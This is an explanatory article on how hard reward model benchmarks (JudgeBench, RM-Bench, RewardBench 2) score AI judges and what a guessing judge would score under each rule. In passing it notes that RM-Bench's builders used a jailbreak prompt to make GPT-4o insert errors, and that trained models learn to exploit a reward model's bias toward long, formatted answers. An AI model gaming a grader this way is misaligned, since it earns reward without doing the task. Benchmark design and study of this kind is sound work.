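# Evaluation formats and chance baselines in hard reward model benchmarks

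## Reward models, AI judges and the hard benchmarks that test them

A reward model benchmark uses prompts with responses of known quality to measure how often an automatic grader picks the right response. The two main kinds of automatic grader are reward models, which give each response a numerical score, and AI judges, which are language models prompted or trained to pick the best of several responses or to rate responses one by one. Developers use both in place of human graders, who are slow and expensive and also make mistakes on hard mathematics or code. Benchmark makers call the better response in a comparison "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Three of the harder benchmarks, JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, use different rules to turn a grader's judgments into a score, so the same percentage means different things on different benchmarks.

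### Scoring alone and comparing side by side

Most reward models are modified language models. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. A developer copies a language model, replaces the final layers that produce text with a layer that outputs one number, and trains the result on prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the second model to score higher. If the reward model overrates long answers, the second model learns to write them. Best-of-N sampling is simpler and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

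Training needs a link between two scores and one preference. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses to a prompt *x* have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that the first is the preferred one is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

The right-hand form shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible.

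*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with real scores from a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B, which rated three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation, which says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The second version wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" and scored 4.47. Under the formula, this lead of 0.01 gives the correct response a probability of 50.25%. The third version kept the error, added a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66. Against this version, the correct response's probability drops to about 45.5%. Benchmarks mostly discard these margins and record only whether the chosen response outscored the rejected one, so the first comparison counts as a full success and the second as a full failure.

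AI judges vary more in design. In the simplest design, the prompt contains the question and two responses, labelled A and B, and the model states which it prefers. With the more elaborate prompt from the Arena-Hard evaluation, the model writes its own answer first and then analyses the two responses. Some developers fine-tune a model on preference data to act as a judge, and others have several models debate.

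The difference that matters most for scoring rules is whether a system reads the two responses separately or together. A reward model reads the prompt with one response at a time and outputs a number for each, so presentation order cannot affect the result. A pairwise judge reads both responses in a single prompt, and its verdict can flip when their order is swapped. The tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt is called position bias. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs each AI judge twice on every pair, with the order reversed the second time.

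A judge can avoid position bias by rating each response separately, but the ratings tend to be coarse. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), language models asked to rate responses from 1 to 10 tended to give several candidates the same score.

### Why the first RewardBench became too easy

Lambert and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, released the first RewardBench in March 2024. Its core is 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Scores on some sections were close to the maximum from the start. The top model in the 2024 paper scored 96.9% on Chat and 97.3% on Reasoning, but only 76.8% on Chat Hard, which includes pairs that other researchers had written to fool AI judges. Tan and colleagues later reported scores of up to 97% on the reasoning sets, and Wu, Yasunaga and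 colleagues (2025) reported in *reWordBench* that the best reward models scored 95% or more on RewardBench. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) still used the benchmark but described it as close to saturation, meaning that top scores are too near the maximum to separate good models from better ones.

Some pairs in the Chat section were easy to judge. One hundred pairs compared a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, and another 95 compared Llama 2 70B with Guanaco 13B. Liu and colleagues object that such pairs are easy to make but test the wrong thing. A reward model can get them right by recognizing a strong model's style, without checking the content.

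That objection does not apply to the Reasoning section, which pairs reference solutions to 447 maths problems with incorrect ones, and 984 correct programs with buggy versions. Tan and colleagues think contamination is likely here, though they do not test for it, because the maths pairs come from PRM800K, a dataset that many developers also use to train reward models. Wu and colleagues found that in every maths pair the correct response has its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one has it under the heading "# Answer". When they swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in some cases from above 95% to 73%. That is still well above the 50% expected by chance, so formatting does not fully explain the near-perfect maths scores, but it accounts for a good part of them.

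### Building comparisons without the shortcuts

JudgeBench takes both responses in each pair from the same model, so neither comes from a stronger one. Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that gets a question right only some of the time will also have trouble telling its correct responses from its incorrect ones. They collected questions with known answers from existing hard datasets of college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming-contest problems. They sampled several responses to each question from GPT-4o, graded them automatically, and dropped every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. After some further filtering, they paired one correct and one incorrect response to each remaining question, which gave 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. In one pair, both responses calculate the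 capacity of a noisy communication channel using similar-looking formulas, but one gets the correct answer of 0.5 bits and the other gets 0.7925.

Drawing both responses from one model also prevents a judge from favouring its own text over another model's, as language models often do. Automatic checkers sometimes fail a correct solution because of its formatting, and a judge could then pick the response labelled correct by format alone. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, re-grade the responses, and discarded any on which it disagreed with the checker.

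JudgeBench's design still puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge, because the pairs come from questions that are hard for GPT-4o. To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues made another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes JudgeBench as both sets together, so readers need to check whether a JudgeBench score covers 350 pairs or 620.

RM-Bench deliberately varies style, which JudgeBench holds roughly constant, because reward models may learn to reward length and formatting in themselves. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts in which the longer response was chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets, a mild bias that training then amplifies.

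Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench from 1,327 prompts: 529 on maths, 441 on safety, 228 on code and 129 on chat. (One passage of their paper gives 183 for chat, but only 129 fits the total.) For chat, they had GPT-4o write a correct response, then used a jailbreak prompt (one that gets round a model's safety training) to make it insert factual errors. Human annotators checked that the first version was accurate and the second was not. For maths and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one response that passed the answer check or unit tests and one that failed.

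The safety pairs are built differently. For 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the rejected response is a needless refusal. For 284 harmful prompts, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one comes from an uncensored version of Llama. Because the two responses to each harmful prompt come from different models, the old objection to strong-versus-weak pairs partly applies here.

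Each response comes in three styles. The first is GPT-4o's default, a long answer in Markdown, the markup behind headings, bold type and bullet points. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o strip the Markdown to make a plain version, then summarise the plain version to make a concise one. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The wrong response has the longer or more heavily formatted style in three comparisons, the correct response does in another three, and the styles match in the remaining three.

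The strength of the style contrast varies by domain. A chosen chat response averages 40 tokens (word fragments) in its concise form and 423 with Markdown. In code the averages are 503 and 664, so differences in length are much less able to mislead a reward model. The method also depends on faithful rewriting, because a 40-token summary of a long wrong answer has to keep the false statement that made it wrong.

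RM-Bench reused much of the first RewardBench's pool of prompts. Malik and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that first version, went after new ones. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions that people put to chatbots, which the researchers obtained with the users' consent, and a software check found no overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. The responses come from 20 language models, with some written by people. The benchmark has six domains:

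| Domain | Prompts | Correct response | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate, according to two AI judges | Contain factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Break the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Matches the answer most models reached, after a check by hand | Reach a different answer |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a harmful request, wholly or in part | Comply with it |
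| Focus | 495 | Answers the prompt | Answer a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several equally valid answers | Invalid answers |

In every domain but Ties, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. Ties covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), each Ties prompt has one or more correct responses and three or more incorrect ones, and the domain has its own scoring rule.

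Some labels in RewardBench 2 are more reliable than others. A short program can check whether a response avoids a given letter, but factuality labels rest on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with spot checks by the researchers. They discarded around 30% of the items because the two models disagreed, and those items may well have been the hardest. If both models missed a subtle error, the item could still have a wrong label. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models have more trouble catching errors that models make naturally than errors they make on instruction. They still used both kinds because natural errors alone would have yielded too few prompts.

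### Four ways to score the verdicts

The first RewardBench uses pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge or reward model prefers the response labeled better. Position-consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge prefers that response in both presentation orders, and JudgeBench scores AI judges with a version of this that allows for ties. RM-Bench's hard accuracy covers only pairs in which the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted than the correct one. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts on which the one correct response ranks above all N−1 others. RewardBench 2 uses it with N = 4 in every subset except Ties, so a random guess is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a pair.

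## Working out what a judge with no knowledge would score

The chance level is the expected score of a judge whose verdicts carry no information about correctness. It depends on both the scoring rule and the kind of judge, and the familiar baselines, 50% on a pair and 25% on a set of four, are each based on one particular combination. A judge that flips a coin scores 50% when it sees each pair once. If the benchmark shows every pair in both orders and counts it as correct only if the judge is right both times, the same judge scores 25%, and a judge that always picks the first response scores 0%.

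A judge with no knowledge would score at chance rather than zero, because picking the wrong response every time requires information about which one is right. Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on preference data with the labels flipped, as controls, and one of them scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2, which is worse than guessing. That model had learned a good deal about quality, but its preferences were reversed.

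### Five judges that know nothing

The coin-flipper makes a new random pick for every comparison, even when the same two responses come back in the other order. The first-position judge always picks the response that comes first in the prompt. The random scorer gives each response a fixed random number, so it always prefers the same one of any two responses. It represents a reward model that has learned nothing. The always-tie judge rates every comparison as a tie. The style-only judge picks the longer or more heavily formatted response, and picks at random when the styles match.

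These are idealisations, but real systems come close to some of them. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested CLM-v0.1-8B, which chooses between responses by comparing numerical representations of the texts. The model behaved very nearly like a random scorer. Swapping the order of the responses changed its choice in only 0.02% of cases, and its accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench was indistinguishable from guessing. PandaLM, one of the judges that Tan and colleagues ran on JudgeBench, declared a tie in 479 of 700 verdicts.

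Tan and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from a language model's output. A judge should therefore give the same verdict each time it reads the same prompt. But swapping the two responses changes the prompt, and a judge with no idea which response is right may pick either one for incidental reasons. Modeling that judge as a coin-flipper means assuming that its verdicts on the two orders are unrelated.

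### One pair, shown once

With one correct and one wrong response, a judge that picks by coin flip is right half the time. So is a judge that gives each response a random score, because either score is equally likely to be higher.

The first-position judge scores *f*, the share of pairs in which the correct response comes first. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much AI judges' verdicts shift with the wording of the prompt. Its early version always put the correct response first, and most judges scored a perfect 1.000 solely because of this layout. The corrected version presents every item in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" scores 0.500.

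Unbalanced labels cause the same problem in tasks where there is no order to swap. Nandakishore also ran CLM on HaluEval, which asks whether a piece of text contains a hallucination (an invented fact). CLM gave every item the same answer and scored 58.1%, the share of items for which that answer was correct. The difference from 50% was statistically significant, but Nandakishore points out that the relevant baseline is a judge that always gives the same answer, and CLM did no better than that.

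The chance baseline depends on how a benchmark scores ties. The accuracy formula that Liu and colleagues give for RM-Bench requires the correct response to score strictly higher than the wrong one, so a tie counts as a failure and a judge that always ties scores 0%. If a tie earned half a point, the same judge would score 50%. Under the strict rule, a judge with no knowledge that ties on a share *t* of pairs scores (1−*t*)/2. This hardly matters for most reward models, since their scores run to many decimal places, but it matters for an AI judge that rates each response from 1 to 10. If that judge picked whole numbers at random, it would tie on a tenth of pairs and score 45%.

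### Right in both orders

Position-consistent accuracy, which *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes as standard practice for AI judges, requires both verdicts on a pair to be right. The coin-flipper has a one-in-two chance of being right each time, and the two flips are independent, so it gets both right on

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{4}$$

of the pairs. The same multiplication applies to any test that demands repeated success. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) works through a case with five options per question and ten independent attempts, where a random guesser gets all ten right on about one question in ten million.

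The first-position judge scores 0%. The correct response comes first in only one of the two orders, so this judge gets every pair right once and wrong once. The random scorer still scores 50%. Its scores for the two responses don't change when they swap places, so it is right in both orders or in neither.

Averaging the two verdicts, instead of requiring both to be right, removes these differences. All three judges then have an expected score of 50%, and the first-position judge scores exactly 50% because it is right in one order and wrong in the other on every pair. Nandakishore lists 50.0% on JudgeBench for a baseline that always picks the first response. That is correct for order-averaged accuracy, but the baseline would score 0% under JudgeBench's own two-order rule.

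One formula covers all three judges. Suppose a judge never declares a tie and picks the same response in both orders on a share *c* of the pairs. On the other pairs its verdicts contradict each other, so it fails them. On the consistent pairs it has settled on one response, and without knowledge that response is the correct one half the time. Its score is therefore

$$\text{chance level}=\frac{c}{2}$$

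The coin-flipper agrees with itself on half the pairs, so it scores 25%. The value of *c* is 0 for the first-position judge and 1 for the random scorer.

The formula also covers guessers in between. A judge that picks the first response with probability *p*, independently each time, chooses the correct response in both orders with probability *p*(1−*p*), because it must pick the first position once and the second position once. This probability is highest, at 25%, when *p* is 0.5, and position bias in either direction lowers it, for example to 21% when *p* is 0.7 and 9% when *p* is 0.9.

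A chance level between 25% and 50% requires something other than position to link the two verdicts, such as a consistent preference for longer answers. Many real judges have chance levels in this range. In Tan and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter judge gave no ties or unreadable verdicts and contradicted itself on 18.86% of pairs. An equally consistent judge with no knowledge would score 40.6%. A position-consistent score of 40% could therefore come from a judge that has some knowledge but often contradicts itself, or from one that has no knowledge and rarely contradicts itself.

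### What JudgeBench does with ties

JudgeBench's rule is slightly more lenient. Tan and colleagues count a pair as correct if the judge picks the right response in both orders, or picks it in one order and declares a tie in the other. Two ties or two contradictory verdicts count as incorrect.

Consider a guesser that declares a tie with probability *t* on each run and otherwise flips a coin. On any one run it picks the correct response with probability (1−*t*)/2. It can pass a pair in two ways. Two correct picks have probability ((1−*t*)/2)². One correct pick and one tie, in either order, have probability 2 × *t* × (1−*t*)/2, which is *t*(1−*t*). Adding them gives

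$$\frac{(1-t)^2}{4}+t(1-t)=\frac{(1-t)(1+3t)}{4}$$

With no ties, this is the coin-flipper's 25%. The score rises at first as *t* increases, because a pair with one tie passes if the other guess is correct. The expression expands to (1 + 2*t* − 3*t*²)/4, and its slope, (2 − 6*t*)/4, is zero when *t* is one third. At that point the guesser passes 33.3% of pairs, the highest score it can reach. The score then falls as double ties become common, returning to 25% when *t* is two thirds and reaching 0% when the judge always ties.

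The tie rates in Tan and colleagues' results are large enough to change the chance baseline. JudgeLM-33B tied on 92 of its 700 verdicts, and a guesser with the same tie rate would score about 30%. At PandaLM's tie rate of 68%, a guesser would score 24%.

Unreadable verdicts raise a similar problem. Prometheus2-bgb-8x7b, another judge in the same tests, gave no usable decision in 246 of 700 verdicts, according to the paper's table of verdicts. A guesser that failed to answer that often would score 10.5% if one unreadable verdict made the whole pair count as wrong, and 33.3% if an unreadable verdict counted as a tie. The chance level can thus triple depending on how the scoring code treats unreadable verdicts, which few readers would think to check.

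The formula *c*/2 still works with ties if *c* is the share of pairs for which the two verdicts together produce a winner. A judge with no knowledge picks the correct response in half of those pairs on average, so its expected score under JudgeBench's rule can't exceed 50%, however it uses ties.

Tan and colleagues give 50% as the score for random guessing and compare both reward models and AI judges with it. This is correct for reward models, which score each response alone, but for AI judges it is the upper limit. A guessing judge reaches it only if its two verdicts, one for each order of the responses, always yield a winner. Tan and colleagues attribute many fine-tuned judges' scores below 50% to truncated responses, ties or invalid verdicts, and inconsistency between the two orders. Truncation hides part of the evidence from the judge, but the other two lower the chance level, so part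 of the shortfall comes from using 50% as the baseline.

One way to avoid the dependence on ties is to forbid them. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) asked AI judges which of four named experts an answer was imitating and did not let them decline. Kassis recommends shuffling the names and forcing a choice because order and abstention otherwise drive the score. With both controls, the chance level is 25%.

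### One correct response among four

Several kinds of guesser would score the 25% baseline on RewardBench 2's best-of-four format. An AI judge that sees all four responses at once and picks one at random is right a quarter of the time. So is a judge that gives each response a random score, since each is equally likely to score highest. A judge that always picks the first response also scores 25% if the correct response is equally likely to be in any of the four positions.

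The level drops if the judge compares responses two at a time. To pass, it must prefer the correct response to each of three rivals, and for the coin-flipper that means winning three independent flips:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{8}=12.5\%$$

If the correct response must also win each comparison in both orders, each of its three rivals divides the chance score by four instead of two, and the score falls to 1/64, or about 1.6%.

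The random scorer stays at 25% throughout, even though it too has to win three comparisons, because its wins are correlated. The correct response's random number beats the first rival's with probability 1/2. A number that has won once is probably high, so it beats the second rival's with probability 2/3, and after two wins it beats the third's with probability 3/4. The product of these probabilities is 1/4.

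*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a separate benchmark from RM-Bench, ranks reward models and AI judges on one leaderboard, although their chance baselines differ. In its best-of-N test, a reward model or AI judge passes only if it prefers the winning response to every losing one. Reward models give each response a fixed score, while AI judges compare the responses directly. Each winner has at least two losers. With two, a reward model that scored at random would pass 33.3% of the time, and a judge that flipped a coin for each comparison would pass 25% of the time. With four, the rates would be 20% and 6.25%.

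When the correct response ties for the top rating, RewardBench 2 splits the point, giving the judge 0.5 for a two-way tie, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie. This keeps the chance level at 25% however often ties occur. If *j* responses share the top rating, a judge without knowledge has the correct one among them with probability *j*/4 and in that case receives 1/*j* of a point, so its expected score is 1/4. A judge that always rates all four responses equally gets exactly 0.25 on every prompt.

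A stricter rule that gives credit only when the correct response alone has the top rating would lower the chance baseline for judges that use a coarse scale. A judge that assigned whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random would then score 20.25%. If the correct response is rated *s*, the other three responses all fall below it with probability ((*s*−1)/10)³, and averaging this over the ten values of *s* gives the result.

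### Several correct responses

In the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, part of the score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. Suppose there are *k* correct and *m* incorrect answers. A random scorer puts all *k*+*m* of them in a random order, and there are (*k*+*m*)! possible orders, all equally likely. In the successful ones, the correct answers fill the top *k* places in any of *k*! arrangements and the incorrect answers fill the rest in any of *m*! arrangements. The chance of success is

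$$\frac{k!\,m!}{(k+m)!}$$

With seven correct answers to the rainbow question and three incorrect ones, the random scorer succeeds with probability 7! × 3!/10!, which is 1 in 120, or 0.83%. With one correct answer and three incorrect ones, the formula gives 1/4, the usual chance level for best-of-four. A judge that flipped a coin for each of the 21 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect answer would get them all right about once in 2.1 million attempts.

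The full Ties score has no such simple chance level. Its other component tests whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones, and how often a random scorer passes depends on how its scores are distributed. The headline score of RewardBench 2 is a plain average of six domains, so its chance level is uncertain too. Five domains have a chance level of 25% and Ties has one between 0% and 25%, which puts the average between 20.8% and 25%.

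*Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar all-or-nothing rule to a Chinese benchmark with five responses per prompt. Its "exact match" is the share of prompts on which a reward model gets every comparison in the human ranking right. If the ranking has no ties, only one of the 5! = 120 possible orders passes, so the random scorer again has a 1 in 120 chance. Human rankings often contain ties, which raise that chance. If two responses tie for first, two tie in the middle and one is last, 2! × 2! × 1! = 4 of the 120 orders pass, or 1 in 30.

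### Following style alone

The style-only judge ranks RM-Bench's three styles with Markdown first, detailed plain text second and the concise version last. Its expected accuracy in the nine comparisons is as follows.

| Style of the correct response | Wrong response is concise | Wrong response is detailed | Wrong response has Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Detailed | 100% | 50% | 0% |
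| Markdown | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct response has the richer style, and is 100%. Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal cells, where the judge can only guess, and is 50%. Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal and is 0%. The average of all nine cells is 50%, the same as random guessing.

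The 50% on the diagonal relies on the judge guessing when styles match. If the judge instead gave both responses the same score, RM-Bench would mark every such pair wrong, because it requires the correct response to score strictly higher, and the overall average would fall to 33.3%.

If a judge with no knowledge prefers the richer style in a share *s* of mixed-style comparisons, it scores *s* on easy pairs and 1−*s* on hard ones. At *s* = 80%, it scores 80% on easy pairs, 50% on pairs with matching styles, and 20% on hard pairs. Liu and colleagues compare all three accuracies with a random-guessing baseline of 50%, which is right for a judge that ignores style but too high on hard pairs for one that prefers long, formatted answers.

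Actual response lengths don't follow these three steps exactly. In RM-Bench's chat section, a correct response in Markdown averages 423 tokens and a wrong one in plain text 406, so a judge that only counted tokens would have little basis for choosing between them. Lengths can also differ within one style. The detailed plain-text responses average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong. Nandakishore measured a baseline that always picks the longer response, which scored 46.8% on RM-Bench, 46.7% on JudgeBench and 44.1% on the first RewardBench. On RewardBench 2 it scored 22.3%, again below the 25% expected from guessing.

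These scores are low because correct responses in these benchmarks are more often the shorter ones. Length therefore carries a little information about correctness, but a "longer wins" rule uses it backwards. When Nandakishore split RewardBench 2 into pairs, "longer wins" scored 41.8%, so the opposite rule would score about 58% on the same pairs without understanding the text. Unless the benchmark fixes the styles, as RM-Bench does, a style-only judge's score has to be measured.

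### The levels side by side

The table assumes the correct response is equally likely to appear in any position unless the rule fixes the order. "Varies" means the score depends on how often the correct response has the richer style. A dagger marks a level reported in the benchmark's own paper. The other levels come from the derivations above.

| Scoring rule | Coin-flipper | First-position judge | Random scorer | Always-tie judge | Style-only judge |
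|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, one order, ties count as wrong | 50%† | 50% | 50%† | 0% | Varies |
| One pair, average of both orders | 50% | 50%† | 50% | 0% | Varies |
| One pair, right in both orders | 25% | 0% | 50% | 0% | Varies |
| JudgeBench's rule | 25%, or up to 33.3% with ties | 0% | 50%† | 0% | Varies |
| RM-Bench easy, normal, hard | 50%, 50%, 50%† | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50%, 50%, 50%† | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 50%, 0% |
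| Best of four, one pick or four ratings, ties share the point | 25%† | 25% | 25%† | 25%† | Varies |
| Best of four, three comparisons in one order | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 0% | Varies |
| Best of four, three comparisons in both orders | 1.6% | 0% | 25% | 0% | Varies |
| Seven correct answers all above three incorrect | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 2.1 million | 0.83% | 0% | Varies |

Malik and colleagues give the 25% for best of four, the 50% for a single pair and the quarter-point for a four-way tie. Liu and colleagues give 50% for RM-Bench, and *JudgeSense* gives 50% for a judge that always answers "A" across both orders. Tan and colleagues give 50% for random guessing on JudgeBench but don't distinguish between kinds of guesser, so the dagger in that row marks only the random scorer, for which the figure is correct.

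## Scoring pairs in one order, in both, or only when both agree

The simplest way to score a pairwise judge is single-order accuracy, which needs one verdict per pair, with the responses in random order. A benchmark that collects a verdict in each order can instead report order-averaged or position-consistent accuracy. The choice of metric doesn't affect a reward model's expected score, but it can change the score of a judge with strong position bias by around 40 percentage points.

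### What each procedure leaves out

Suppose a judge never declares a tie and always gives a readable answer. It gets a share *a* of the pairs right in both orders and a share *b* wrong in both. On the remaining share *i* it picks the same position twice, so it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its scores are

$$\text{position-consistent accuracy}=a$$

$$\text{order-averaged accuracy}=a+\frac{i}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

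Order-averaged accuracy exceeds position-consistent accuracy by half the share of contradictory pairs. The last expression shows that order-averaged accuracy depends on how far the right pairs outnumber the wrong ones. Position-consistent accuracy does not depend on *b*, so a contradiction counts the same as being wrong in both orders.

Two judges that are each right in both orders on 40% of pairs have the same position-consistent accuracy, 40%. If one is wrong in both orders on the other 60%, its order-averaged accuracy is also 40%. If the other is wrong in both orders on only 10% and right in just one order on the remaining 50%, its order-averaged accuracy is 65%.

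Averaging accuracy over both orders doesn't show how often a judge's verdicts depend on the order. A judge that is right on 65% of pairs and wrong on 35% in both orders averages 65%, the same as the self-contradicting judge, whose verdict changes with the order on half of the pairs.

If each pair's order is drawn at random, single-order accuracy has the same expected value as order-averaged accuracy and needs half as many judgments. It is noisier, because the draw decides the score on every pair where the judge's verdict changes with the order. If a judge contradicts itself in this way on 66 of 350 pairs, redrawing the orders moves its score by about 1.2 percentage points (one standard deviation), even if it always gives the same verdict for the same order. A single run also can't show how many verdicts depend on order.

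### Counting ties and unreadable answers

JudgeBench relaxes position-consistent accuracy by also counting a pair as correct when the judge picks the right response in one order and declares a tie in the other. Tan and colleagues count two ties or two contradictory picks as incorrect because they think the judge is then either guessing or unable to reliably tell the responses apart.

Han and Kim (2026) score verdicts differently in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They had five AI judges re-judge 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the responses of two anonymous systems. A response won if the judge picked it in both orders. Any other combination of readable verdicts was a tie, worth half a point to each side. The table applies four scoring rules to a pair with a known correct response.

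| Verdicts in the two orders | Both must be right | JudgeBench | Han and Kim | Average, ties worth half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, tie | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Right, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tie, tie | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, tie | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules differ most in how they score a right pick in one order and a tie in the other, which can earn nothing, a full point or something in between. Ties can change a score considerably. PandaLM returned 479 ties in 700 verdicts, so it must have tied in both orders on at least 129 of the 350 pairs, and JudgeBench's rule counts all of those as wrong. PandaLM scored 13.14%, but it would have earned 34.2% from ties alone if the benchmark had averaged the two orders and given half a point per tie.

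Ties also distort measures of consistency. Kassis points out that when a judge may declare a tie, the chance baseline for its agreement across orders is not fixed at 50%. A guesser that ties with probability *t* gives the same verdict in both orders on a share *t*² + (1−*t*)²/2 of pairs. That share is 50% with no ties but 81.5% at a tie rate of 90%, where the guesser would look like a very stable judge.

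*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by telling judges not to declare ties and averaging the results from the two orders. The benchmark has 5,352 pairs in which one piece of code or one unit test is correct and the other is not. When judges instead rated each program separately from 1 to 5, roughly half of the pairs tied. Qwen3-8B gave the correct program the higher rating on 38.67% of pairs, the wrong one on 9.69%, and equal ratings on 51.63%. With half a point per tie, it would score 64.5%, which is 6.7 points below the 71.23% it reached by comparing programs side by side. Counting ties as wrong would make that gap 32.6 points.

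The same question comes up for unreadable answers, and there is less agreement on how to settle it. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counts them as incorrect. Han and Kim treat the pair as missing for that judge, which helps a judge whose unreadable answers are mostly on hard pairs. When the software can't parse a reply from Nandakishore's small generative judge, it substitutes the first valid label. Tan and colleagues let an Arena-Hard judge that has reached no verdict after 4,096 tokens continue for up to 4,096 more.

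These choices matter little for most current judges. In *JudgeSense*, however, a Claude Sonnet model refused 24.7% of requests to choose the more relevant of two passages and gave malformed answers to another 22.4%. The benchmark records the two separately because a refusal may reflect a provider's safety policy, while a malformed answer usually reflects trouble following the format.

### JudgeBench's published results

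Tan and colleagues tested existing judges as released, and also tested a range of language models using one prompt from Arena-Hard. That prompt offers five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". Tan and colleagues ignored the difference between slight and significant preferences.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did best. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 80.86% at its highest reasoning setting and 70.57% at its lowest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.14%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.29%, GPT-4o 56.57% and Claude 3 Haiku 33.14%. GPT-4o's score dropped to 50.86% with a prompt that asks only for a choice. The five reward models scored between 59.43% and 64.29%.

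A coin-flipping judge would score only 25%, half the baseline that Tan and colleagues use, so GPT-4o's 50.86% with the plain prompt can reflect a good deal of knowledge. Against their 50% baseline, they conclude that it does no better than guessing and that every fine-tuned judge except Skywork's does significantly worse. If all of GPT-4o's answers with the plain prompt were readable, its accuracy averaged over the two orders was between 50.9%, if it never contradicted itself, and 75.4%, if it contradicted itself on every pair it failed.

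The range is that wide because the paper gives contradiction rates only for the fine-tuned judges. The missing rates also affect its comparison of reward models with language models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64.29%, but the reward model was wrong on all the remaining pairs, while Claude may have been inconsistent rather than wrong on some of them.

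### Rescoring the fine-tuned judges

The published figures are enough to rescore Skywork's two AI judges exactly, because neither judge gave any ties or unreadable verdicts. The table compares them with two Skywork reward models. Counts are out of 350 pairs.

| Grader | Right in both orders | Contradictory | Wrong in both | Position-consistent accuracy | Order-averaged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
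| Skywork 8B judge | 187 | 66 | 97 | 53.43% | 62.86% |
| Skywork 8B reward model | 218 | 0 | 132 | 62.29% | 62.29% |
| Skywork 70B judge | 201 | 64 | 85 | 57.43% | 66.57% |
| Skywork 27B reward model | 225 | 0 | 125 | 64.29% | 64.29% |

Under JudgeBench's rule, the 8B reward model leads the 8B judge by almost nine points. Averaging the verdicts puts the judge ahead by the equivalent of two pairs, effectively a draw. The same change moves the 70B judge from seven points behind the 27B reward model to two points ahead. Sampling error on 350 pairs is about 2.5 points, so that lead is too small to show that the judge is better, but the scores no longer give evidence that the reward model is better.

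Tan and colleagues conclude that reward models generally outperform AI judges. For Skywork's graders, that advantage comes entirely from consistency between the two orders. The 8B judge chose the wrong response in both orders on 97 pairs, compared with 132 for the 8B reward model, but it also chose the correct response in both orders less often.

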